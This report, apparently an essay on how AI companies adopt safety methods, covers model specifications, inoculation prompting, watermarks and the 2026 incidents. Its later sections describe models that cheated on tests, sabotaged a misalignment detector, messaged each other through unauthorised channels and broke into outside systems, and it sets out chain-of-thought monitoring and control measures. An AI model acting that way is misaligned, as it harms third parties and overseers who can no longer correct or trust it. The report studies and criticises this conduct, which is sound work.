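- **The constraints are loose.** Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok behave differently, and all of them have customers. A few companies may lead the field when it matters most, or only one, and it may be too brief a period for the market to punish small differences. People's instructions also leave a lot open. Someone who asks an AI how to vote may have no firm idea of what a good answer would look like.
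- **Some improvements cost almost nothing.** A constitutional crisis is so rare that a model's behaviour in one has no effect on sales, but it could matter enormously. Users may also find it slightly annoying when a model encourages them to think about their values, without being annoyed enough to leave.
- **Early choices change the later constraints.** People who grow up with AI systems that have ethical commitments may be horrified by one that helps with anything legal. People who grow up with obedient ones may see AI as a tool and resent any refusal. Either expectation could sustain itself, and laws and training data could reinforce it.
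- **Early work can make an unavoidable change less chaotic.** Governments will eventually insist that powerful AI does not help to overthrow them. If companies and governments agree on such rules beforehand, there is less risk of a sudden takeover of a company or a conflict between countries that fear each other's AI.

The last reply doesn't depend on early choices persisting. A government might impose the same rule either way, and the benefit would come from having settled the rule calmly.

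MacAskill and Davidson also assume that training makes a model behave at least roughly as its specification describes. Critics consider this too optimistic. One argues that a constitution has only a tenuous connection to the resulting model, because most of the training rewards success at tasks that the company chooses to keep up with competitors. Davidson replied that a target is useful even if training misses it, because people need one to recognise the miss. That is true, but a specification is less valuable than it would be if training reliably produced models that follow it.

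### What the companies have actually changed

OpenAI published five revisions of the Model Spec between May 2024 and December 2025. The largest, in February 2025, expanded it from roughly 10 pages to more than 60 and included an instruction to discuss almost any idea. Later versions said more about teenagers and users in mental distress, after families had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with people who killed themselves. This is the pattern the washing-out argument predicts. When customers, courts or newspapers care about a behaviour, the company changes the rule within months, and the original wording does little to prevent the change.

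Every revision of the Model Spec did keep its ranking of instructions, which puts OpenAI's rules above those of the firms that build on its models, and those firms' rules above the user's. Forethought's idea of institutional inertia could explain why the ranking survived, but so could its usefulness to OpenAI's business. Anthropic also ranks itself, its business customers and their users in roughly that order. Both companies sell models to firms that resell them to the public, so each would have needed some such ranking even without seeing the other's.

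Anthropic changed its specification less often but more radically. If institutional inertia were very strong, the company would probably have kept adding principles to its 2023 list. Instead it replaced the list with a long essay in a different style, although its process for training on short principles already worked. The people and their aims changed less. In 2021, Askell and her colleagues proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and all three ideas are prominent in the 2026 essay.

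AI companies have copied the content of rivals' specifications more readily than their approach to guiding the model. Anthropic borrowed from Sparrow's rules in 2023, and both Anthropic and OpenAI forbid their models to help with weapons capable of mass casualties. But OpenAI still relies more on explicit rules and Anthropic more on the model's judgment. Anthropic's reason, which Forethought quotes, is that training on narrow rules can lead a model to wrong conclusions about itself. A model that must always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't help the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Both companies have put their documents in the public domain, so a rival could legally adopt either one whole. By early 2026 no other leading company was known to have done so, and Google's public guidelines for its Gemini app were far shorter.

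No specification has become the standard, and the two main ones have coexisted for years. That fits Arthur's remark about shared markets better than it fits the story of QWERTY. But the record is short and covers only what companies publish. It is also mostly evidence about common situations, where users notice a bad rule and complain. Stickiness would do the most damage where nobody complains, and the number of revisions is little evidence of whether rules are sticky there.

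In the model of the lead, if companies would have had a specification at the same time anyway, early work is worth only p·q·D − c, where D is the number of years the rule lasts. With p = 0.5 and q = 1, a better rule is worth about 0.17 before costs if it lasts until the next revision four months later, and 2 if it lasts four years. If the early rule is worse than the one a company would otherwise have written, q is negative, and the harm grows the longer the rule lasts.

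### Where an early draft could still matter

The best opportunities for early work are in rare, high-stakes situations. MacAskill and Davidson describe an AI that manages deliveries for a large company and notices that one address has ordered DNA samples and laboratory equipment from several suppliers. It could ignore the pattern or alert the authorities. No customer chooses a logistics system for how it handles such cases, so the company could accept a well-argued rule and lose almost no business, and competition would give it no reason to remove the rule later. But a false alarm could hurt an innocent customer, so someone needs to work out how strong the evidence should be. They also need to write test cases, because a company can't learn from ordinary use whether its model would follow a rule that applies once in ten million conversations.

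Early drafts could also help with new uses that have no settled defaults, which Forethought calls "wet cement". Once millions of people are used to one default, a company may find it hard to introduce another. One example is an AI agent that deals with people other than its user. When Claude ran a vending machine, it sometimes gave very generous deals to people who asked nicely, and models in similar roles can also bargain extremely hard. Nobody has settled how honest such an agent should be with the other side, or whether it should give in to threats. Another example is an AI that sees a user's room through a camera and can infer things the user never meant to reveal.

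Early authors could concentrate on rules that would be good in almost any future. Forethought suggests deep honesty and freedom from loyalty to any small group, but admits that the list is short. Even corrigibility, meaning that a model accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it, has a drawback. It protects against a model with bad goals, but a perfectly obedient model could help a small group seize power.

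For disputed questions like this, Forethought recommends preparing for a change without committing to it. A company could write an alternative specification, consult the people who would have to approve it, build the training data and tests, and try it on a small model used only by its own staff. Anthropic has said it may later want Claude to rely more on its own sense of what is good and less on human correction. If AI progress became very fast, a company that hadn't prepared might keep its old rules because it had no time to test new ones. The same preparation would also let a company make its model more obedient if tests showed that the model's judgment was poor.

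Outsiders can do some of this work, especially the drafting and the test cases. But they can't see how a given sentence in a specification affects a company's training, and the company has no obligation to read what they write. Sparrow's rules reached Anthropic because they were public, short and available when the company was compiling its own list. Carlsmith instead joined Anthropic, after years of writing about the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, and helped write the constitution.

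## What makes a company take up a safety method?

Being public and short helped Sparrow's rules, but publication is not always enough. MONA, the training method against long-term scheming, is public too, and companies have little reason to use it because it reduces performance. Cases like these suggest five conditions that make uptake more likely:

- The method costs little in performance, money or staff time.
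- It deals with a problem that the company cannot ignore.
- Engineers can use it more or less as it comes.
- Somebody inside the company, or close to it, understands the method and argues for it.
- A law requires it, or customers ask for it.

Few methods meet all five conditions, but strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Seat belts and differential privacy are old enough to show how this works over decades.

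### Seat belts

In 1959 Volvo began selling cars with a three-point seat belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. Many earlier belts crossed only the lap and let the upper body fly forward in a crash. Bohlin's belt held the chest and the hips, and a driver could fasten it with one hand. Volvo patented the design but let other carmakers use it for free, so neither price nor availability kept them from adopting it.

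In 1967, Bohlin published a study of 28,000 Swedish accidents in which nobody wearing the belt had died at speeds below about 60 miles per hour. The US government required belts in new cars from 1968, but most Americans did not wear them. For the 1974 model year, it required new cars not to start until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated this so much that Congress abolished the requirement the same year. In the early 1980s, surveys still found that only about 11% of people wore belts.

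Seat belt use in the United States rose once states made it compulsory. New York's law, the first, took effect in December 1984. About 42% of Americans wore belts by 1987, and about 91% by 2024. Carmakers had lobbied for these laws to avoid the much higher cost of airbags. In 1984 the federal government had told them to install airbags or automatic belts unless states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws.

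Later pressure therefore determined the date of adoption, which came a quarter of a century after the invention. Bohlin's early work mostly affected which belt people ended up wearing. Without it, the 1968 rule might have required a worse belt. In the model in the lead, most of the benefit came from q·D, here a better belt that has lasted more than 60 years.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the publisher chooses ε. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith set out the theory in 2006 and showed how to provide the guarantee by adding random noise. For a simple count, the noise has an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, a town's published count of people with some disease will typically be wrong by about two, and one person's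 data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of 1.65. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate numbers.

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy in 2008 for OnTheMap, a website that shows where people live and work. Google followed in 2014 with a system for collecting statistics from its Chrome browser, such as how often software hijacks people's settings. Apple announced in 2016 that it would use differential privacy to learn which words and emoji people type. Both companies wanted data that would have looked intrusive to collect directly.

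The largest use of differential privacy came with the 2020 census. American law forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that identifies a person. Bureau staff found that they could reconstruct individual records from the 2010 census tables and, using commercial data, correctly identify about 52 million people. The first 2020 tables with the new protection came out in August 2021, 15 years after the theory. John Abowd, an economist who had worked on OnTheMap, led the change as the bureau's chief scientist.

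The Census Bureau already had a legal duty to protect people's privacy, and it used differential privacy in OnTheMap within two years of the method's invention. Google and Apple adopted it when they wanted more data from their users. The timing of its use in the 2020 census depended on the census schedule and the alarming results of the bureau's own test. In each case, the theory left the level of privacy to the adopter. For its first 2020 tables, the bureau chose a total ε of 19.61, which allows one person's data to change the probability of a published result by a factor of more than 300 million. That is a worst case, and the real risk may be far lower. Developers of early safety methods should expect the organizations that adopt them to choose the settings themselves.

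### Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting

In February 2025, researchers led by Jan Betley and Owain Evans at the nonprofit Truthful AI reported a problem they had found by accident and called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw but no hint of it. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The retrained model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

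Companies had good reason to take the finding seriously, because it suggested that a small amount of bad training data could spoil a model's behaviour in general. It was also easy to repeat. Researchers at Imperial College London got malicious answers 40% of the time by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports advice. Within four months OpenAI had published its own study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), which showed that reinforcement learning could also cause the problem if it rewarded wrong answers. OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature that they could use to increase or reduce the behaviour. They also took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and removed the misalignment by training it on about 200 harmless examples.

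*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, October 2025) describes an easier remedy. In one example, the training data teaches a model to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, but the developer wants only the capitals. The researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples. When they removed it after training, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. They explain that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does less to change the model's general habits.

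The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training and removed it afterward. In all three settings they tried, these models misbehaved much less than models trained without the line, though they still learned the narrow habit in the data, such as writing insecure code. The method needs no extra data and no change to the training objective.

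Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* that month. Their training prompts asked for the bad behaviour, for instance code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. In four settings, this reduced the behaviour without much loss of the skills they wanted to teach. They also found that prompts that bring out the behaviour more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards, which gives a quick way to choose a prompt. Fabien Roger and Samuel Marks, two of the paper's senior authors, worked at Anthropic.

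Anthropic is the developer known to use the method, which involves telling a model during training that cheating is allowed. In November 2025 it described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to lie and sabotage. When researchers asked this model to help with code for the safety study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment. Training on human feedback fixed its behaviour in chats but not in programming. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, permitting the cheating greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings made it worse. Anthropic said it was already using such prompts to train Claude, in case it fails to detect some cheating.

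A frontier developer was using a remedy nine months after the problem was first reported. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* attributes the success of Evans's research partly to clear results, which he thinks should fit into a sentence or two with few caveats, and partly to fellowships that brought new people to the problem. The remedy's low cost probably mattered as much. Anthropic was already studying how models cheat in training and might have found the remedy alone, but without the outside finding it would have had less reason to expect that cheating on code would lead to sabotage. A reasonable guess is that the outside finding brought the remedy forward by a few months to a year.

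Inoculation has a serious flaw. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the one from training, even if it says the opposite. The effect weakened but did not disappear when the researchers trained a model on its own outputs or included written reasoning, which is closer to what Anthropic does. Other remedies had the same flaw. After training on a mix of insecure code and harmless data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But even with only 20% insecure code in the mix, the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt told the model to format its answer as Python code.

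In September 2026, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* reported that inoculation prompting also failed in at least one of its repeated reinforcement learning runs. A variant that first trains the model on specially written text worked in every run of that test, but other versions of the text did not work as well. Anthropic had therefore adopted a useful and easy-to-use method before anyone knew how often it would fail.

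### Text watermarks that waited for a law

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. A language model often has several plausible next words, and, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) explains, a watermark influences which one it picks. In a simple version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at every step, and the model leans towards one of them. Someone with the key can then take a passage of n words, count the number g that come from the favoured half, and calculate

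z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

For text without the watermark, z is usually close to zero. If 60% of the words in a 200-word passage come from the favoured half, z is 2.8, which happens by chance about once in 400 passages. At 400 words, the same share gives a z of 4, which happens by chance about once in 30,000 passages. Short passages are therefore hard to identify. Mathematics is also hard to identify, because the model has few alternative words.

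The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked on a method for watermarking AI-generated text after he joined OpenAI's safety researchers in 2022. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had had a working tool for about a year without releasing it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* describes a company survey in which almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark. According to the Wall Street Journal, the survey question assumed that a rival had no watermark. OpenAI also worried that people could easily remove the watermark by rewording the text, and that it might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a foreign language.

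Google put its own watermark, SynthID-Text, into Gemini in 2024 without waiting for a law to require it. It tested the watermark on about 20 million answers and found no meaningful difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers. It then published the method and the code. Fear of losing users therefore did not stop every company from watermarking, although Google had fewer chatbot users to lose.

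The European Union's AI Act gives companies much less choice about marking AI-generated content. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The transition period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December (Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026). According to Hamit's *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply. The code does not require a watermark in free-form text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

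OpenAI announced its watermark in October 2026 "in response to EU regulatory requirements", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026). In ChatGPT it applies only within the EU, and businesses that build on OpenAI's models elsewhere can choose to switch it on. Anthropic, which also gave the law as its reason in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), decided to mark the text of its new models worldwide.

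The law set the date for both companies, but early research affected what they built. IT-Online reports that Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's published method. Because the law covers all the big providers, users in Europe can't avoid watermarks by switching between them, which also weakens the concern raised by OpenAI's survey.

The benefit may still be small. In OpenAI's tests, replacing a quarter of the words in 400-token passages with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 17%, so a student who wants to cheat can beat the watermark. At first, only approved researchers and expert organisations can use OpenAI's detector. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) adds that Claude's mark may show up in a person's own writing if Claude only proofread or translated it, so an honest student may have to explain the watermark.

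### How methods travel

Publishing a paper is the easiest way to offer a method to every company at once, but the method can go unused for years. Anthropic adopted SynthID-Text about two years after Google published it, when the law gave Anthropic a reason to. Papers also leave out many of the details engineers need, as happened with RLHF.

Open-source tools such as Inspect solve part of that problem by giving engineers working code, but somebody has to maintain it as companies' systems change.

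Fellowships and hiring bring in people who know things about a method that were never written down, and who can argue for it and answer colleagues' objections. Inoculation prompting and activation oracles both reached Anthropic through people who already worked there or worked with its staff. Such personal ties seem to be the fastest route to adoption, but they mainly help companies that safety researchers want to join. Staff at a company without them may never hear the argument for a method from someone they trust.

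Contracts let a company buy a test it can't or won't build itself. They can also give outsiders access to unreleased models, which publishing a paper doesn't. But the company decides what to buy and when to stop, as OpenAI's terms for its embedded evaluators show.

### Safety start-ups and their customers

A start-up can combine several of these routes, since it sells a finished product, employs people to install it and can raise money from investors as well as donors. Supporters argue that it also learns more than a research group would about how customers use AI. For example, it might monitor agents inside a bank or catch attempts to misuse a model as they happen. Large organisations are used to buying such services and may find it easier to sign a contract than to make a research prototype reliable.

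There is some evidence that developing safety methods early can lead industry to adopt them later. In 2024 Cisco, which sells network equipment and security software, bought Robust Intelligence, a start-up that tested AI models for weaknesses and filtered attacks on them. Cisco then built an AI security product on the start-up's technology and could offer it to customers who would not have read safety papers.

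A safety start-up may end up working on whatever its customers will pay for. A bank wants to stop a chatbot from leaking account details, but it has much less reason to pay for research on whether the next generation of models will deceive their developers. A start-up may begin with research on deception and move to preventing leaks when it needs revenue. If its product sells well, another company would probably have done the same work. Some critics also argue that unreliable AI spreads more slowly, so a firm that fixes its everyday faults may hasten the more serious danger. Others reply that money and national rivalry drive the AI race whether or not anyone fixes those faults.

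Anthropic, which began as a company of safety researchers, took up interpretability and inoculation prompting unusually quickly, but it dropped its pledge to pause when competition made the pledge harder to keep. A start-up is therefore a good place to develop methods that customers already partly want. Work on rare disasters needs funding from donors, governments or a company whose leaders believe in it.

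### The insularity criticism

The close ties that help a method reach a company may also protect the method from criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field whose members share offices, friends and funders, train their own researchers, publish on their own forums and often skip academic peer review. One foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. University researchers who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they do not engage with earlier academic work.

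The article also describes the scientists who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago. They badly wanted the apes to have language, and they read too much into what the apes did. Researchers who worry about scheming AI could make the same mistake, especially if the people who check their work share the worry.

Defenders of the field's publishing habits say that conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest ones take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Academic review in computer science is also often poor, because overworked reviewers increasingly leave it to chatbots.

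Inoculation prompting offers some evidence for both sides. Tan and colleagues warned in their first paper that some prompts could still bring the bad behaviour back. A fuller account came six months later from a team that included Tan as well as Betley and Evans, who had discovered emergent misalignment. Researchers in the field can evidently criticise their own methods, and here they did so faster than a journal would have. But Anthropic was already using the method by then, and the critics had worked on it from the start. An outsider with no stake in it might have asked different questions.

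Insularity in the safety community also limits which companies take up a method. A company that distrusts the community may dismiss a result that no one outside it has checked. Review by academics outside the field takes a few months, a delay that matters least when the method is developed several years before companies would use it.

### What an early developer can prepare

Early developers of a safety method have most control over how much performance it loses and the form in which it is released. They can measure the loss, work to reduce it, and publish code that runs on the systems companies use. They can't make a company care about a danger, but they can make it harder to ignore by finding a clear example that the company's staff can reproduce in a few days.

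The developers of a safety method can also partly prepare the people at companies who would use it, by training researchers whom companies may later hire and by working with a company's staff before a paper is finished. This works best with companies that already take the risk seriously, so a developer who wants wider uptake should also look for allies at companies that don't.

Laws and customer demand determined when companies adopted seat belts and watermarks, and researchers have little control over either. But they can have a working method ready when lawmakers need one. The AI Act, as quoted by United Nations University, requires marking AI-generated content only "as far as this is technically feasible". A company would struggle to argue that marking is infeasible when a rival has published a method and uses it in its own chatbot.

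## What should early developers do once companies pay for safety themselves?

Once a law or an alarming failure gives companies a reason to pay for a safety method, its early developers have to decide whether to keep working on it. In 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one writer on an effective altruism forum argued that donors should expect little from safety work that companies now have good reason to do themselves.

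### Why outside work may replace a company's spending

Safety work protects a company's reputation and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation. A company that cares only about profit pays for the most useful safety work first, so each additional dollar earns less than the one before. It stops when another dollar spent on safety would earn no more than a dollar spent on making its models more capable. If donors then pay for part of the same safety work, the company can leave that part to them and spend the money it saves on capabilities.

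The following example uses this report's own numbers. Suppose an extra dollar spent on capabilities always earns a company $1.50. If the company already has S million dollars' worth of safety work, the next dollar's worth earns it

3 − S/100

dollars. The company stops at S = 150, where the next dollar of safety also earns $1.50. If a charity now does $30 million of the same work and gives the company the results, the company still stops at a total of $150 million. It pays for only $120 million of that and moves $30 million to capabilities. The charity has made nobody safer and has helped to speed up AI.

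An alarming incident raises the return on safety. If the formula becomes 5 − S/100, the company stops spending at $350 million and pays for many projects it would have ignored before. A charity that funds one of those projects after the incident is probably only saving the company money, though the same grant would have added to safety work before it.

The argument's author allows for exceptions. People who care about catastrophic risks may do the work better than commercial interests require, and some companies may spend more on safety than is profitable. The author also thinks donors have wasted little money this way so far, because until recently companies had little commercial reason to work on catastrophic risks.

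### When outside work still adds something

In the example, it makes no difference whether the charity works more cheaply than the company, because the company still stops at the same total. But an outside group can make the company's own safety work cheaper. Suppose it publishes free software that halves the cost. The company then pays $112.5 million for safety work that would have cost $225 million. The amount of safety work rises by half, but the company also has $37.5 million more for capabilities. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free evaluation software, may have had this kind of effect.

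Some work is worth paying for only if several companies share the cost. Suppose a new test costs $40 million to develop, anyone can copy it, and it would earn each of five companies $15 million. Together they would earn $75 million from it, but none develops it alone because a company could earn $60 million by spending the same $40 million on capabilities. No company would have paid for the test, so an outside group that develops it isn't replacing company spending.

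Outsiders may also do better work in ways that a company has no reason to pay for. A company can stop looking for a fault once its models pass the tests that customers and regulators know about, but someone who worries about deceptive models will keep looking. Outsiders can also assess a company independently, which its own staff can't do.

Other work changes how much a company wants to spend on safety. If a new law adds 50 cents to the return on each dollar spent on safety, the company in the original example spends another $50 million of its own money. The forum author therefore recommends funding policy advocacy, along with technical work that companies have little reason to do.

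Companies also take time to adjust their safety efforts. The author thinks OpenAI's safety effort had fallen behind its models' abilities before the Hugging Face incident. If so, outside work that reached OpenAI in spring 2026 could have added to its safety effort, even if the same work arriving in autumn would only have replaced work that OpenAI would have paid for itself.

### What changed after the Hugging Face incident

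In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers. The models were not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they got around this restriction, exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems, mainly to cheat on the test. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

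OpenAI already had a method that might have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face. In chain-of-thought monitoring, an AI system reads the reasoning a model writes down as it works and looks for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI used this on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Still, the problem was more that OpenAI hadn't used the method everywhere it was needed than that nobody had developed one.

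OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, though it did not say how many. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they must pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the models being monitored.

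OpenAI changed its training to address what had gone wrong. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI now gives more reward to models that ask for help or stop when a task is broken or impossible. It is also training them to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them.

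These changes had other causes besides the incident. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also found that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the incident, might be dangerous enough at hacking to reach the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, at which OpenAI had committed to pause development. Early work on frontier safety policies may deserve some credit for the pause, though it is impossible to tell how firmly OpenAI would have kept the commitment without a public embarrassment a few weeks earlier.

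Some of OpenAI's own earlier research was ready when it was needed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new test, based on the incident, in which models could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack in 56% of cases, and Astra in none. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running alignment projects. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and a test modelled on one failure is weak evidence about other failures.

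Anthropic had incidents of its own. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after an outside tester's environment had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what it did next:

- It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models until new safeguards were in place.
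- It paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks.
- It built detectors that block a model's attempt to escape from a test and alert a person.
- It asked outside testers to check that each task can be solved, tell the model exactly what it may do, and monitor it as it works.

Anthropic made its largest staffing change before the July incidents. In April it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, because its models were becoming more attractive to attackers and its staff were using many more AI agents. It also froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Growing capabilities had therefore already increased its demand for safety work. But this effort had largely missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, where the failures happened.

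Pressure on the companies continued into November. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, announced on 9 November. A week later, OpenAI named its first embedded evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". If lawsuits like this succeed, companies will gain even more from investing in safety, and they will pay for more of the work that donors used to fund.

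### What companies still leave undone

A company that spends more on safety will not necessarily spend the money on the most neglected problems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. An AI model identified 1,178 of these as work on safety or reliability and sorted them by subject. The researchers then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses of AI, and divided the credit for joint papers among institutions.

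Companies concentrated on training models to behave well and on testing them, mostly before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of university papers. Companies published 8 papers on misinformation, while universities published 53. Companies published 6 papers on behavioural problems such as flattery, persuasion and addiction, and universities published 16, but no paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Only four papers in the collection discussed the moderation and filtering that companies use in their products.

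Strauss and colleagues attribute these gaps partly to commercial incentives, since a company may not want to publish evidence that its product harms people. They also blame a preoccupation with human extinction, which they think draws researchers towards speculative dangers. Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation, because the universities did not do much better. A search of titles and abstracts can also miss relevant papers, and companies may study these problems without publishing anything.

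The Hugging Face incident points to other gaps. By July 2024, Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers on AI control or on interactions among many AI systems. Two years later, a large group of agents worked together to get out of OpenAI's control. OpenAI is now paying for research on both problems. Anyone who had worked on them in 2024 would have had a useful lead, although unpublished company work may have made it shorter.

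Companies still struggle to find dangerous behaviour before it causes trouble. In September, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as that seen in the July incidents. It has added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Tests like these find kinds of failure that a company already knows about. Outsiders can add more by looking for kinds it doesn't yet know about, but they should expect companies to lose interest in that search after a year without results.

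### Should safety researchers let warning signs happen?

The forum author also makes a more uncomfortable argument. If safety work makes AI systems fail less often in public, it may remove the warning signs that would have led to stronger rules. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk.
2. This awareness leads to more safety effort, which reduces visible failures, and people then relax again. Like a thermostat, society tends to return to the level of effort that recent failures seem to justify.
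3. Outside work that prevents visible failures therefore mostly replaces effort that the failures would have caused.
4. The level of effort that seems justified may be far too low, for example because models have learned to hide their faults.
5. Once AI systems can take over the world, inadequate safety may lead to a takeover and leave no time to learn from failures.
6. If ordinary effort will not be enough by then, the best hope may be large but survivable failures beforehand that frighten governments into a treaty.

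On this view, preventing such failures too early could be slightly harmful. The author would like companies to hold back some methods for controlling untrustworthy AI until the systems are dangerous enough to need them, then use them fully. They suspect the thermostat works similarly for harms short of human extinction, since visible problems also make liability laws more likely.

The author concedes that the thermostat works unevenly and that governments may do too little or too much. The author also says early failures might prompt safety work that prevents larger ones, so the harm from suppressing them is probably small. The argument doesn't count against ambitious research that leaves current models unchanged, or against work on verifying a treaty. The author doesn't know when AI systems will be able to take over, and says it could be soon.

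One objection to keeping safety methods secret is that warning signs hurt people. OpenAI's agents obtained some of Hugging Face's private data, although Hugging Face had no part in the test. In a worse case, proposed as an example of a useful warning sign, AI systems copy themselves out of a company and hack more data centres and cryptocurrencies before people contain them. Nobody can guarantee that people would contain them. A researcher who could have prevented the attack would also find it hard to justify her secrecy to the victims.

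Warning signs may also go unnoticed. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. At Anthropic, the earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed its failure. These companies needed better monitoring to see their warning signs, so some safety work increases the number of warning signs that companies notice.

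Even a failure that everybody notices may not produce strong rules. The political response to the 2026 incidents has been real, but it is far from a treaty. The incidents gave new energy to an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026), and they preceded California's lawsuit and a voluntary White House accord.

The warning could also come too late. OpenAI already had monitors and a large engineering staff, and it still took more than five weeks to restart its largest run after tracing the attack to its own agents. A company that postponed control until its models were capable of taking over would have to recognise when they had reached that point, and then get control working when the danger was greatest.

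The objection is strongest against work that only makes models look safe, such as training them not to show behaviour that testers dislike. It is much weaker against monitoring, evaluations and public incident reporting, which help people see failures while they are still small. The author also thinks lobby groups with plans ready could have a lot of influence after a large failure. Early developers can prepare such plans without letting the failure happen.

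### Hand over, stay independent or join

Once companies pay for a safety method, its early developers can hand it over and move to a neglected problem. This makes sense if the remaining work is mostly engineering, which a company can do better with its own staff and systems. The obvious next problems are those with no paying customer, such as understanding new kinds of failure or verifying that companies and countries keep their promises.

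Some early developers should probably move to policy work. Another writer on the same forum argues that without regulation, careful companies adopt costly safety methods and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and take the lead. Monitoring that adds 20% to the cost of running a model could have this effect. The writer admits that the weakest part of the argument may be its assumption that caution slows companies down, and a company that avoids a disaster may save much more than the monitoring costs. But a law requiring every company to monitor its agents would remove any disadvantage to the careful ones.

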